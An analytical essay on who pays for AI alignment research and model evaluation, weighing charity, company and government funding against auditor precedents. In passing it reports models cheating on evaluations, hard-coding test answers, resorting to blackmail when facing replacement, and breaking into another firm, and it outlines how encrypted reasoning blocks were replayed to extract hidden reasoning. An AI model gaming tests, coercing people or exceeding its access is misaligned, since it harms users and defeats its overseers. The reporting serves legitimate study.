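| Published alignment methods | If it uses them | Yes | The commercially useful part | Authors usually give them away on purpose | Mostly not |
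| Researchers trained by charities | If it hires them | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Yes, on a modest scale |

### Testing before release

When outside researchers find a fault in a model before its release, they save the company from discovering it later, when the consequences would be worse. For instance, Business Standard reported that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by accessing hidden information.

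It is less clear that the company would otherwise have had to buy the test. Companies test their own models anyway, and for most of METR's history a developer could release a model without any outside report. That is changing. A company that signed the September 2026 accord has promised to work with an outside evaluator, so it saves a fee if the evaluator works for free. The saving is even clearer in the Hugging Face break-in, because a company whose models have attacked another firm has to find out what happened.

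OpenAI isn't free-riding on METR if it has offered to pay and METR has refused. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR also turns down money from people who work at the companies it evaluates. The charge would fit a company that asked an evaluator to work for free when the evaluator would have accepted payment. In October 2026, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC.

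METR's donors still have to pay for the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". An evaluator that won't charge the company it evaluates must rely on donations and public money unless someone finds another way to collect money from the industry.

### Testing by governments

The AI Security Institute's tests also cost the companies nothing, but some have no commercial substitute. Although a company can hire more virologists, it can't hire officials who know from secret intelligence what a particular terrorist group is trying to make. Without the Institute, a company would probably replace the tests that resemble its own and do without the rest.

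A government can pass a law that makes companies cover the cost of its inspections, whereas a charity can only ask for money. If ministers decide not to charge, the company is using a public service on the terms the government has set. Taxpayers may dislike those terms, but their complaint is mainly with the ministers, unless the companies lobbied against a fee.

### Published methods

Much of the published research comes from people in training programmes. The best known is MATS, a charity that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* counts more than 220 papers since late 2021 and credits its fellows with helping to develop several techniques, including sparse autoencoders and activation engineering. Sparse autoencoders separate a model's tangled internal activity into pieces that people can sometimes interpret. Activation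 engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering that activity while the model runs.

Companies would have done some of this work themselves. Anthropic's researchers published their own results on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, within weeks of an outside group publishing its results. Nobody knows whether companies would have developed the other methods without outside researchers.

Charging companies for a safety method could also defeat its purpose. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd discusses the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a model safe. He argues that the lower research can push this tax, the more likely companies are to accept it when they come under pressure. A donor who agrees with Kidd wants companies to use the method, so it would be foolish to charge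 them for it, and the subsidy they receive is one the donor intended.

A paper from August 2026, which MATS lists among its fellows' research, fits the accusation better. It shows how outsiders could read the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies hide this reasoning partly to protect their intellectual property. They send it to the user's software in encrypted blocks, which the software returns with the next request. The researchers found that a block from one model also worked with other models from the same company, so they gave blocks from a strong model to a weaker, less guarded one and got it to print the reasoning. In 315,320 blocks that people had left in public repositories, they found 182 credentials, such as passwords.

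The researchers reported the flaw to the AI companies and suggested fixes. Technology companies routinely pay for security work like this, and here it protected the AI companies' own secrets. Unless the companies paid a reward for the report, donors helped fund work the companies would otherwise have had to buy.

### Trained researchers

The free-riding charge is most convincing when a company hires someone a charity has trained. MATS gives each fellow $1,250 a week for 12 weeks and up to $2,000 a week for computing, a total of at most $39,000 before housing, meals, offices and staff. Kidd says most fellows spend far less than their computing budget. MATS accepts more than 80 per cent of fellows for another six to twelve months of funded research. Coefficient Giving gave MATS nearly $40 million in 2025, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

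A company that hires a MATS graduate also benefits from the programme's screening of applicants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. Kidd suggests that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab might earn around $350,000. If a recruitment agency charged 20 per cent of that for finding one, its fee would be $70,000.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many graduates make this move. MATS says that 631 people have taken part and that 75 per cent of its alumni now work in alignment, transparency and security. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among their employers but doesn't say how many work at each. In January, Kidd said that 80 per cent of 446 fellows had permanent AI safety jobs, but he included some independent researchers living on grants. Neither percentage distinguishes between jobs at companies and jobs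 at charities.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS. Most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent of the whole group, worked at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. These figures are rough because Clay relied partly on AI tools to collect the data, made a personal judgement about who counted as working in safety, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Still, they suggest that donors are mostly training people for other nonprofits, and that the companies hire only a minority of them.

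A few MATS graduates go on to make models more powerful. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which covers the programme's early years, lists three. Two of them worked at Anthropic, at least partly on pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. Donors who gave money to make AI safer can fairly resent having paid to train these researchers.

If charities stopped supporting training, companies would have to train more people themselves. Anthropic already runs its own paid fellowship because, it said at the launch, safety research needs "a broader pool of researchers". Taking companies' money is also less awkward for MATS than for METR, because MATS doesn't publish verdicts on their models. Kidd says many organisations already donate model credits to MATS.

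The companies do contribute to the training. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mentor fellows, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Nina Panickssery, for example, worked under Anthropic's Evan Hubinger in the summer of 2023 and wrote an award-winning paper on steering Llama 2, a Meta model. She then joined Anthropic. A mentor's time is expensive, but mentoring also lets the employer assess a possible recruit at length.

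Much of the financial benefit of the training goes to the researchers. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that if workers can take a skill to any employer, competition for them will raise their pay until they receive most of what the skill is worth. Staff who left EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. A company that pays this much isn't getting trained staff for free. But it can fill its vacancies sooner, which is valuable when, as Kidd reports, hiring managers have the money and can't find enough good people. So the companies are free-riding here, but only on the training of the graduates they hire, and they keep only part of its value.

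### Charity for rich companies

The harshest critics of outside evaluation say that charities and governments do the companies' testing for free and get almost nothing in return. The companies are very rich, and they can usually ignore the results.

American taxpayers pay part of the cost too, because gifts to research charities reduce the donor's tax bill. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of someone with an income of $5 million who donates $1 million. The first $25,000 earns no relief and the rest earns 35 per cent, so the donor saves $341,250 in federal tax, about a third of the gift.

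The post mainly argues that donations are better spent on political campaigning than on technical research, because research matters only if companies adopt it, and without legislation they can choose not to. It adds that few others will fund campaigning, since gifts to lobbying groups earn no tax relief in the United States and many foundations can't or won't make them. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, spent $310,000.

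The post overstates the neglect somewhat. Its author searched 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three policy grants, but a reader pointed out several more, and the author conceded that the search was too crude. One of the campaign groups the post recommends started with $20 million from Anthropic, so companies will sometimes pay for political work, though they are unlikely to pay for campaigns to stop them building their next model.

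*We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar argument about watchdogs. METR could not take money from the OpenAI Foundation, but it could take money from a donor with no ties to the industry. Such money is scarce, and donors cannot spend the same money on both training a company's future staff and funding watchdogs or campaigns.

How much donors lose depends on whether the field is short of money. *Stop donating to AI safety research* itself observes that grantmakers are struggling to spend what they have, and METR can't find enough researchers. If the companies paid for MATS, donors might not be able to buy much more research with the savings, although they could fund more campaigning. Where researchers are scarcer than money, an evaluator may lose more when a company hires its best researcher than when the company doesn't pay for the training. Whether the public also loses depends on what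 the researcher does at the company.

Some donations also come from money that people made at AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic employees plan to give away billions. The company's success created that wealth, but it would be wrong to count the donations as a payment by Anthropic, because the money belongs to the employees and giving it away costs the other shareholders nothing. METR's policy would rule out such donations anyway.

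### What the companies give back

Companies also publish safety research that outsiders use for free. In one project from Anthropic's fellowship, researchers had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning. Anthropic reports that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only if both models started from the same base model. Anyone who trains a model on another model's output needs to know this, and can read it for free.

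A company that publishes a lot of work like this, unlike a rival that publishes little, can fairly say that it contributes to shared knowledge as well as drawing on it. Providing tokens and model access is a weaker defence against the charge of free-riding when they go to evaluators, because nobody can test the company's model without them.

### What companies would pay for anyway

Some alignment research makes AI products better. A coding agent that passes tests by writing the expected answers into the program is useless to a customer, so the company will spend money to stop it from doing this. In Tsoy's model, customers pay for this kind of safety. Some people conclude that donors can leave alignment to the market.

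*Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* lists services that an alignment business could sell, such as audits, attacks on a client's model to find its weak points, and explanations of how the model works internally. One reader replied that the profitable parts of alignment are not the parts that need extra effort from people worried about the biggest risks. Another had spent three months looking into selling explanations of models' inner workings. A venture capital firm and the start-up programme Y Combinator both thought the ideas weren't far enough along. Some potential customers thought the service would be nice to have, but said they could often just rerun a language model that gave a bad answer. This reader was still trying to understand models with a single layer, so the market may be better now, though the customers' reasoning would still apply to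 many everyday errors.

Customers pay to fix failures that they notice and can't easily work around. They have little reason to pay for ways to catch a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, because the product works perfectly until then. They also won't pay to contain agents that a company uses only in its own research. The company has a reason to fund that work, but a weaker one than the public does. It has even less reason to look for evidence that its next model is too dangerous to sell.

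Donors care most about research that the companies would otherwise have gone without. Funding it doesn't save the companies any money, so it is hard to accuse them of free-riding on it. The argument for charging them has to be that they create the risk. Free-riding is a fairer description when donors fund work that makes models follow instructions more reliably, and donors could sensibly leave most of that work to the companies. The boundary is not always clear. METR's discovery that an OpenAI model cheated on evaluations was useful for judging the model's dangers, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the finding, because its customers wouldn't want the model to cheat on their work.

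### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object to outside evaluation altogether. They argue that because leading experts have warned of human extinction and disagree widely about how likely it is, a company should have to prove that its work is safe before it continues. Under outside evaluation, the company carries on unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and governments have to find that proof, and the company may not even have to act on it. If these critics are right, making companies pay for evaluations would not fix the main problem.

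*Shifting the burden of proof* takes a milder view. It accepts that tests are useful but objects to assuming a model is safe because the evaluators found no problems. It argues that developers should have to provide evidence of safety themselves.

Whether companies have to pay for better safety tests depends on what they must show before releasing a model, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. Ninety models pass, and ten of those, or 11 per cent, are dangerous. If companies may release any model that passes, all 90 go on sale and nobody has to pay for a better test. If a company must instead show that a model has less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the test has to catch about 96 per cent of the dangerous models. The company then has to pay for the improvement,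 because it can't sell anything without it. Drug makers pay for clinical trials for the same reason.

The critics are right that an evaluation proves little when it finds no danger. The AI Security Institute says that its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe. But the companies did not have the burden of proof to begin with, so it is unfair to say that evaluators relieved them of it. A business can generally sell a new product unless a law requires approval, and no such law covered AI models when METR and the Institute began their work.

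Companies that had to prove their models safe would still need somebody competent to check the proof. METR already does much like this when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Legislators would also need to know what good evidence looks like before they could demand it, and evaluators are working that out.

The critics also say that evaluation has drawn donors' money and researchers' attention away from the campaign for binding laws. This claim is harder to assess, because nobody knows what those donors and researchers would otherwise have done. Kidd thinks evaluations help the campaign, because policymakers respond to concrete demonstrations, such as one of a model deceiving its users.

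A strict burden of proof also has drawbacks. Drug regulators have sometimes kept useful medicines from patients. AI companies might be unable to prove that an advanced model is safe however much they spent, in which case the rule would amount to a ban. Some of the rule's supporters would welcome a ban, but people who think disaster is unlikely would not.

If a law required companies to prove that their models were safe before selling them, free outside testing would become a much larger subsidy. Companies can do without outside tests today, but under such a law, every donated test that supplied part of the proof would save a company money it would otherwise have to spend.

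## What happens to alignment research when companies fund it?

A company that pays for outside research can change it by choosing the topics, hiring the researchers or giving other donors a reason not to contribute. Several AI companies have funded outside researchers since 2023, so there is some evidence of how their funding affects research.

### Grants since 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at just over $10 million, including the foundations' and Tallinn's contributions. The Meridian Institute, an independent administrator, ran the fund at first and made the initial grants in 2024. The money helped SecureBio build a test of whether AI models could assist with dangerous virology, according to the Frontier Model Forum's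 *Latest from the FMF*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an association founded by the same four companies, took over the fund. That December the Forum announced 11 grants, chosen from more than 100 proposals. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

OpenAI started its own $10 million programme in December 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academics, nonprofits and individuals, and $150,000 to graduate students for a year's work. OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks. Its preferred topics included how weak supervisors can control stronger models and how to read a model's internal workings.

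OpenAI's nonprofit parent gave away $7.6 million in 2024. That included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research and $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows that it received only $4,433 in donations and about $687,000 from investments that year, so it paid for the grants almost entirely out of savings. The company may also have made grants directly, which these figures would not include.

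OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company. In March 2026 it promised to give away at least $1 billion within a year. Some of this will go to independent testing and basic safety research, but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) also lists health research, jobs and children's mental health, so alignment researchers may receive only a small part of the money.

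Anthropic's 2024 programme was closer to procurement than to grant-making. It invited outsiders to propose evaluations of dangerous abilities, or tools for building such evaluations. Successful applicants ran a pilot for a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the result. Applicants could also distribute or sell their work elsewhere, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of what it bought.

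Its 2026 programme has clearer terms. Anthropic is offering $5 million, plus model access and technical help, for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees work independently and must publish their tests as open-source projects that any developer can use. However, Anthropic chose the subject and issued guidance on what makes a good test, including that it should catch models that are too cautious as well as models that do harm. This advice is sensible, and it also suits Anthropic commercially because its customers dislike needless refusals.

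The companies have the least control over the money they give to the UK's Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the Institute cut more than 800 applications to 101, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant did not influence the selection. This is credible for this round because the Institute had already vetted the proposals when OpenAI joined.

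The future of *The Alignment Project* is less certain. In February 2026 the Institute expected to open another round that summer. It later wrote on the project's page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that other academic grants would follow.

### Working inside a company and outside it

Many companies also run fellowships, which fall somewhere between a grant and a job. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, for four months each. Its researchers pitch projects, and the fellows choose among them. More than 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship. More than 35 per cent of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme is partly a recruitment scheme.

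Anthropic's terms for fellows are generous. It pays them $3,850 a week, about three times what MATS pays, and allows around $15,000 a month each for computing, compared with $8,000 in the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Each fellow costs Anthropic roughly $125,000, excluding mentors' time. Eighty fellows would cost about as much as the whole AI Safety Fund.

Fellows still don't get the same access to a company's models as its employees. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with public and open-source models. OpenAI's new programme, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives fellows credits for its models but no access to internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can use such credits to send a model questions and study its answers, but the credits are of little use for studying how the model was trained or what happens inside it. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, gives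 safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its product Tinker, but these help only with research that can be done using Tinker.

Access matters more for some research than for others. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, while outsiders are at least as good at theory and at ideas that don't fit a company's plans. The Alignment Project's grants for economics and mathematics fit that division. Researchers inside a company can also get their results used more easily. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) using only a few examples, which became a key part of the company's safeguards.

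Donors are starting to narrow the gap in pay and computing. In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says Resolution will pay well above the usual nonprofit and academic rates, but can't match the shares that frontier companies offer. Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs.

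Those shares can make it harder for employees to speak freely. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and could lose their shares if they broke it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never enforced this and would change it. The agreement covered criticism, not research papers, but a researcher with a fortune in company shares may still hesitate to investigate whether the company's main product is dangerous.

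A company can also deprive an internal project of resources without forbidding it. An outside researcher who already has a grant can finish the work even if the company dislikes its direction.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems far cleverer than themselves. It called this problem superalignment and promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to it. Alignment researchers need compute, or computing power, to train models and run experiments on them.

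Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to this amount. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, even though it was using far less than it had been promised. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. In 2026 Tech Brew reported that the New Yorker had put the team's share of computing at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

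One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The table shows how much the method matters, using invented figures in which OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, used 100 in the first year, and then tripled its use every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
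| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |
| *All the company's computing* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | |

The promise covered only computing secured "to date", so it would have shrunk relative to the company's resources as the company grew. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1 per cent in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. Disbanding the team made that claim much harder to believe, though OpenAI moved its members to other research groups. Holmes thought this could have advantages (*Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*). OpenAI disbanded a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months.

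The figure of 20 per cent came up again in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that new monitoring was adding about that much to the computing power needed for the work it covered, and that OpenAI would not charge customers for it. The monitoring watches today's riskiest work, so it doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, which was for research into controlling future systems. But it suggests that OpenAI can find the computing power when it thinks its own operations depend on it.

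OpenAI's superalignment team had to request its share of the company's computing power every quarter, in competition with product teams. Nobody outside could check how much it received, and OpenAI faced no penalty for giving it less than promised. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is tiny by comparison, but once the company has handed the money over, its managers can't take it back for a product launch.

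### Does company money steer research?

The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared the topics that different sponsors funded, and showed that companies tended to favour questions about products they could sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which showed that some industries had funded whole lines of research to support their position in court or in politics.

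Sponsors may influence the answers too. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference. However, a drug trial evaluates the sponsor's product, which makes it more like an evaluation of a particular AI model than like research into a general method. I expect company money to influence the answers in alignment research less than the choice of questions.

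*The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as tests on large models, and neglect alignment theory and work on small models. The ARM Fund, which wrote it, raises money for independent researchers and competes with company programmes for influence, so it isn't a neutral judge. But the AI Safety Fund's latest grants fit the pattern. About half concern biological or computer attacks, and none is for alignment theory.

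*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five AI companies and six universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the product, such as bias. These findings concern the companies' own research, not their grants, and someone who mainly fears a catastrophe may think the companies have chosen well.

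Companies' interests can also change. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) identified three neglected areas that they expected companies to have little reason to take up: building deliberately misaligned models to study them, safety when many AI systems interact, and designs that are safe from the start. All three have since received at least some company money. Anthropic's fellows work on the first, the AI Safety Fund has paid for work on the second, and the Alignment Project is funding an attempt at the third by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In one Anthropic project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies would resort to blackmail when they faced replacement. The finding reflected badly on Anthropic, though also on its competitors.

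A company can steer a field without interfering in any single project. If it receives 100 good proposals and funds the 20 that are most useful to it, all 20 researchers may do honest work and publish everything, and the field will still shift towards the company's interests. A right to publish doesn't prevent this. Other funders can correct this shift by paying for the work companies leave out, so steering does far more damage when companies provide most of the funding.

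### Does it drive out other donors?

So far there is little sign that company funding leads donors to give less. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the companies' programmes were also growing. Its grant to Resolution is about 16 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, and it made most of its largest-ever grants against catastrophic risks in 2026. This doesn't prove that company money has no effect, because donors might have given even more without it.

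Studies of government grants suggest looking at whether company funding changes how much money alignment research gets from other sources. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) followed more than 8,000 American charities and found that a $1,000 grant reduced other donations by about $750, mostly because the charities put less effort into fundraising, not because donors lost interest. University science seems to work differently. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimated that a 1 per cent rise in federal money went with a 0.41 per cent rise in money from nonprofits.

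If alignment charities behaved like those in the first study, the donors' money would still be available. A charity that stopped asking Coefficient Giving for help would leave more for others, including those that can't take company money. But that charity would then depend on a sponsor that could stop funding it.

Researchers are harder to replace than money. A company that pays fellows three times what charities pay and then hires a third of them may leave fewer people for independent projects, even if every donor gives as much as before.

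The donors aren't entirely separate from the industry either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a possible $40 billion a year of new philanthropy to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Much of the alternative to company funding may therefore come from the companies' shareholders, and it would shrink if AI shares fell. Shareholders who donate their own money do at least choose for themselves what to fund.

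### Does it buy reputation?

OpenAI announced its safety fellowship on 6 April 2026, a few hours after the New Yorker published a long investigation that criticised the company for disbanding its safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted the timing and pointed out that the fellowship pays outsiders to work at arm's length instead of rebuilding those teams. The timing proves little, because OpenAI must have planned a programme with dates, mentors and office space well before the investigation was published, though it could still have chosen when to announce it.

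A company's wish for a good reputation isn't a reason to refuse its money, just as a university library is no worse because the donor wanted it named after the family. But if a company gets the credit when it makes the announcement, it has less reason to follow through. OpenAI won praise for its 20 per cent pledge in 2023, and the public learned ten months later that the team hadn't received the promised share. A company's wish for credit can also benefit the public if the credit comes only after the company has paid, and if it names the recipients and the amounts. The AI Safety Fund names its grantees, while Anthropic's 2024 programme is much harder to check.

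A bigger worry is that the grants could persuade legislators that the companies don't need regulation. A $5 million grant programme would be a bargain for a company if it delayed a law that would cost the company hundreds of millions. I know of no evidence that the grants described here have had this effect, but the tobacco industry funded medical research for decades partly for that purpose.

### Does better alignment speed up AI?

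Some critics think that alignment research can make matters worse whoever pays for it, because a model that does what people want is a better product. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach to build ChatGPT, which set off much of the current AI race.

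Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that companies would soon have found a similar method anyway, because they had strong commercial reasons to look for one. He thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate what the models could do and made later progress more sudden. He also thought that researchers needed this simple method before they could develop better ones. The first argument is persuasive, but it also implies that donors didn't need to pay for much of this work.

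In Gan's model, faster racing cancelled roughly 30 per cent of the benefit of better safety research, but the real loss will depend on the kind of research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on popular safety tests with their general ability. On several tests the two rose closely together, so a developer could make its models look safer just by making them more capable. On other tests the two did not rise together, and more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

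A company that chooses which alignment research to fund has a reason to prefer work that also improves its product, and that work is the most likely to speed up AI development. Research on detecting when a model is hiding its intentions carries less of that risk, but customers have little reason to pay for it.

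## What happened in other industries when the inspected paid the inspector?

When a company funds an evaluation of its own product, its money could affect the findings as well as the choice of question. In a developer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses its assessor and pays it directly, so an assessor that wants more work from the company has a reason to be lenient. Factories, borrowers, drug makers and listed companies have paid for checks on themselves in similar ways for decades, and economists have tried to measure how much the payment affects the results. This is usually difficult because nobody knows what an inspector paid by someone else would have found.

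### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues got round this difficulty with a field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where the High Court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

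The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

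The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the audit rules for those plants in 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
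| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Hardly ever | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat checks, called backchecks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants still under the usual system, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate those plants' audits were.

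Auditors under the usual system reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that only 41 per cent were. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the backchecks. A false reading in that range lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

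The new rules cut these false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some plants in both groups never submitted a report, and adjusting for this reduces the improvement from 23 percentage points to 19. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

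Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they had good reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations.

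The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator seldom did much to a plant slightly over the limit, but when it found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

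### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show which part of the new rules made the difference, because every plant under them got the whole package and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, the plants could have kept looking for a lenient one. Without backchecks, auditors could have kept the extra money from a higher fee. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the measurements.

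Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The researchers hadn't randomised that change, so something else could have caused the jump. They also found tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the usual system after a backcheck there. Both findings are hints about the effect of checking auditors' work, and neither shows that changing who pays would have been enough.

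The money in the central pool was raised for the study, not collected from the plants, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a compulsory charge for an auditor they hadn't chosen. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call those figures far from definitive.

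### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors used to pay the rating agencies for these ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

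*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. An improvement in the economy wouldn't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

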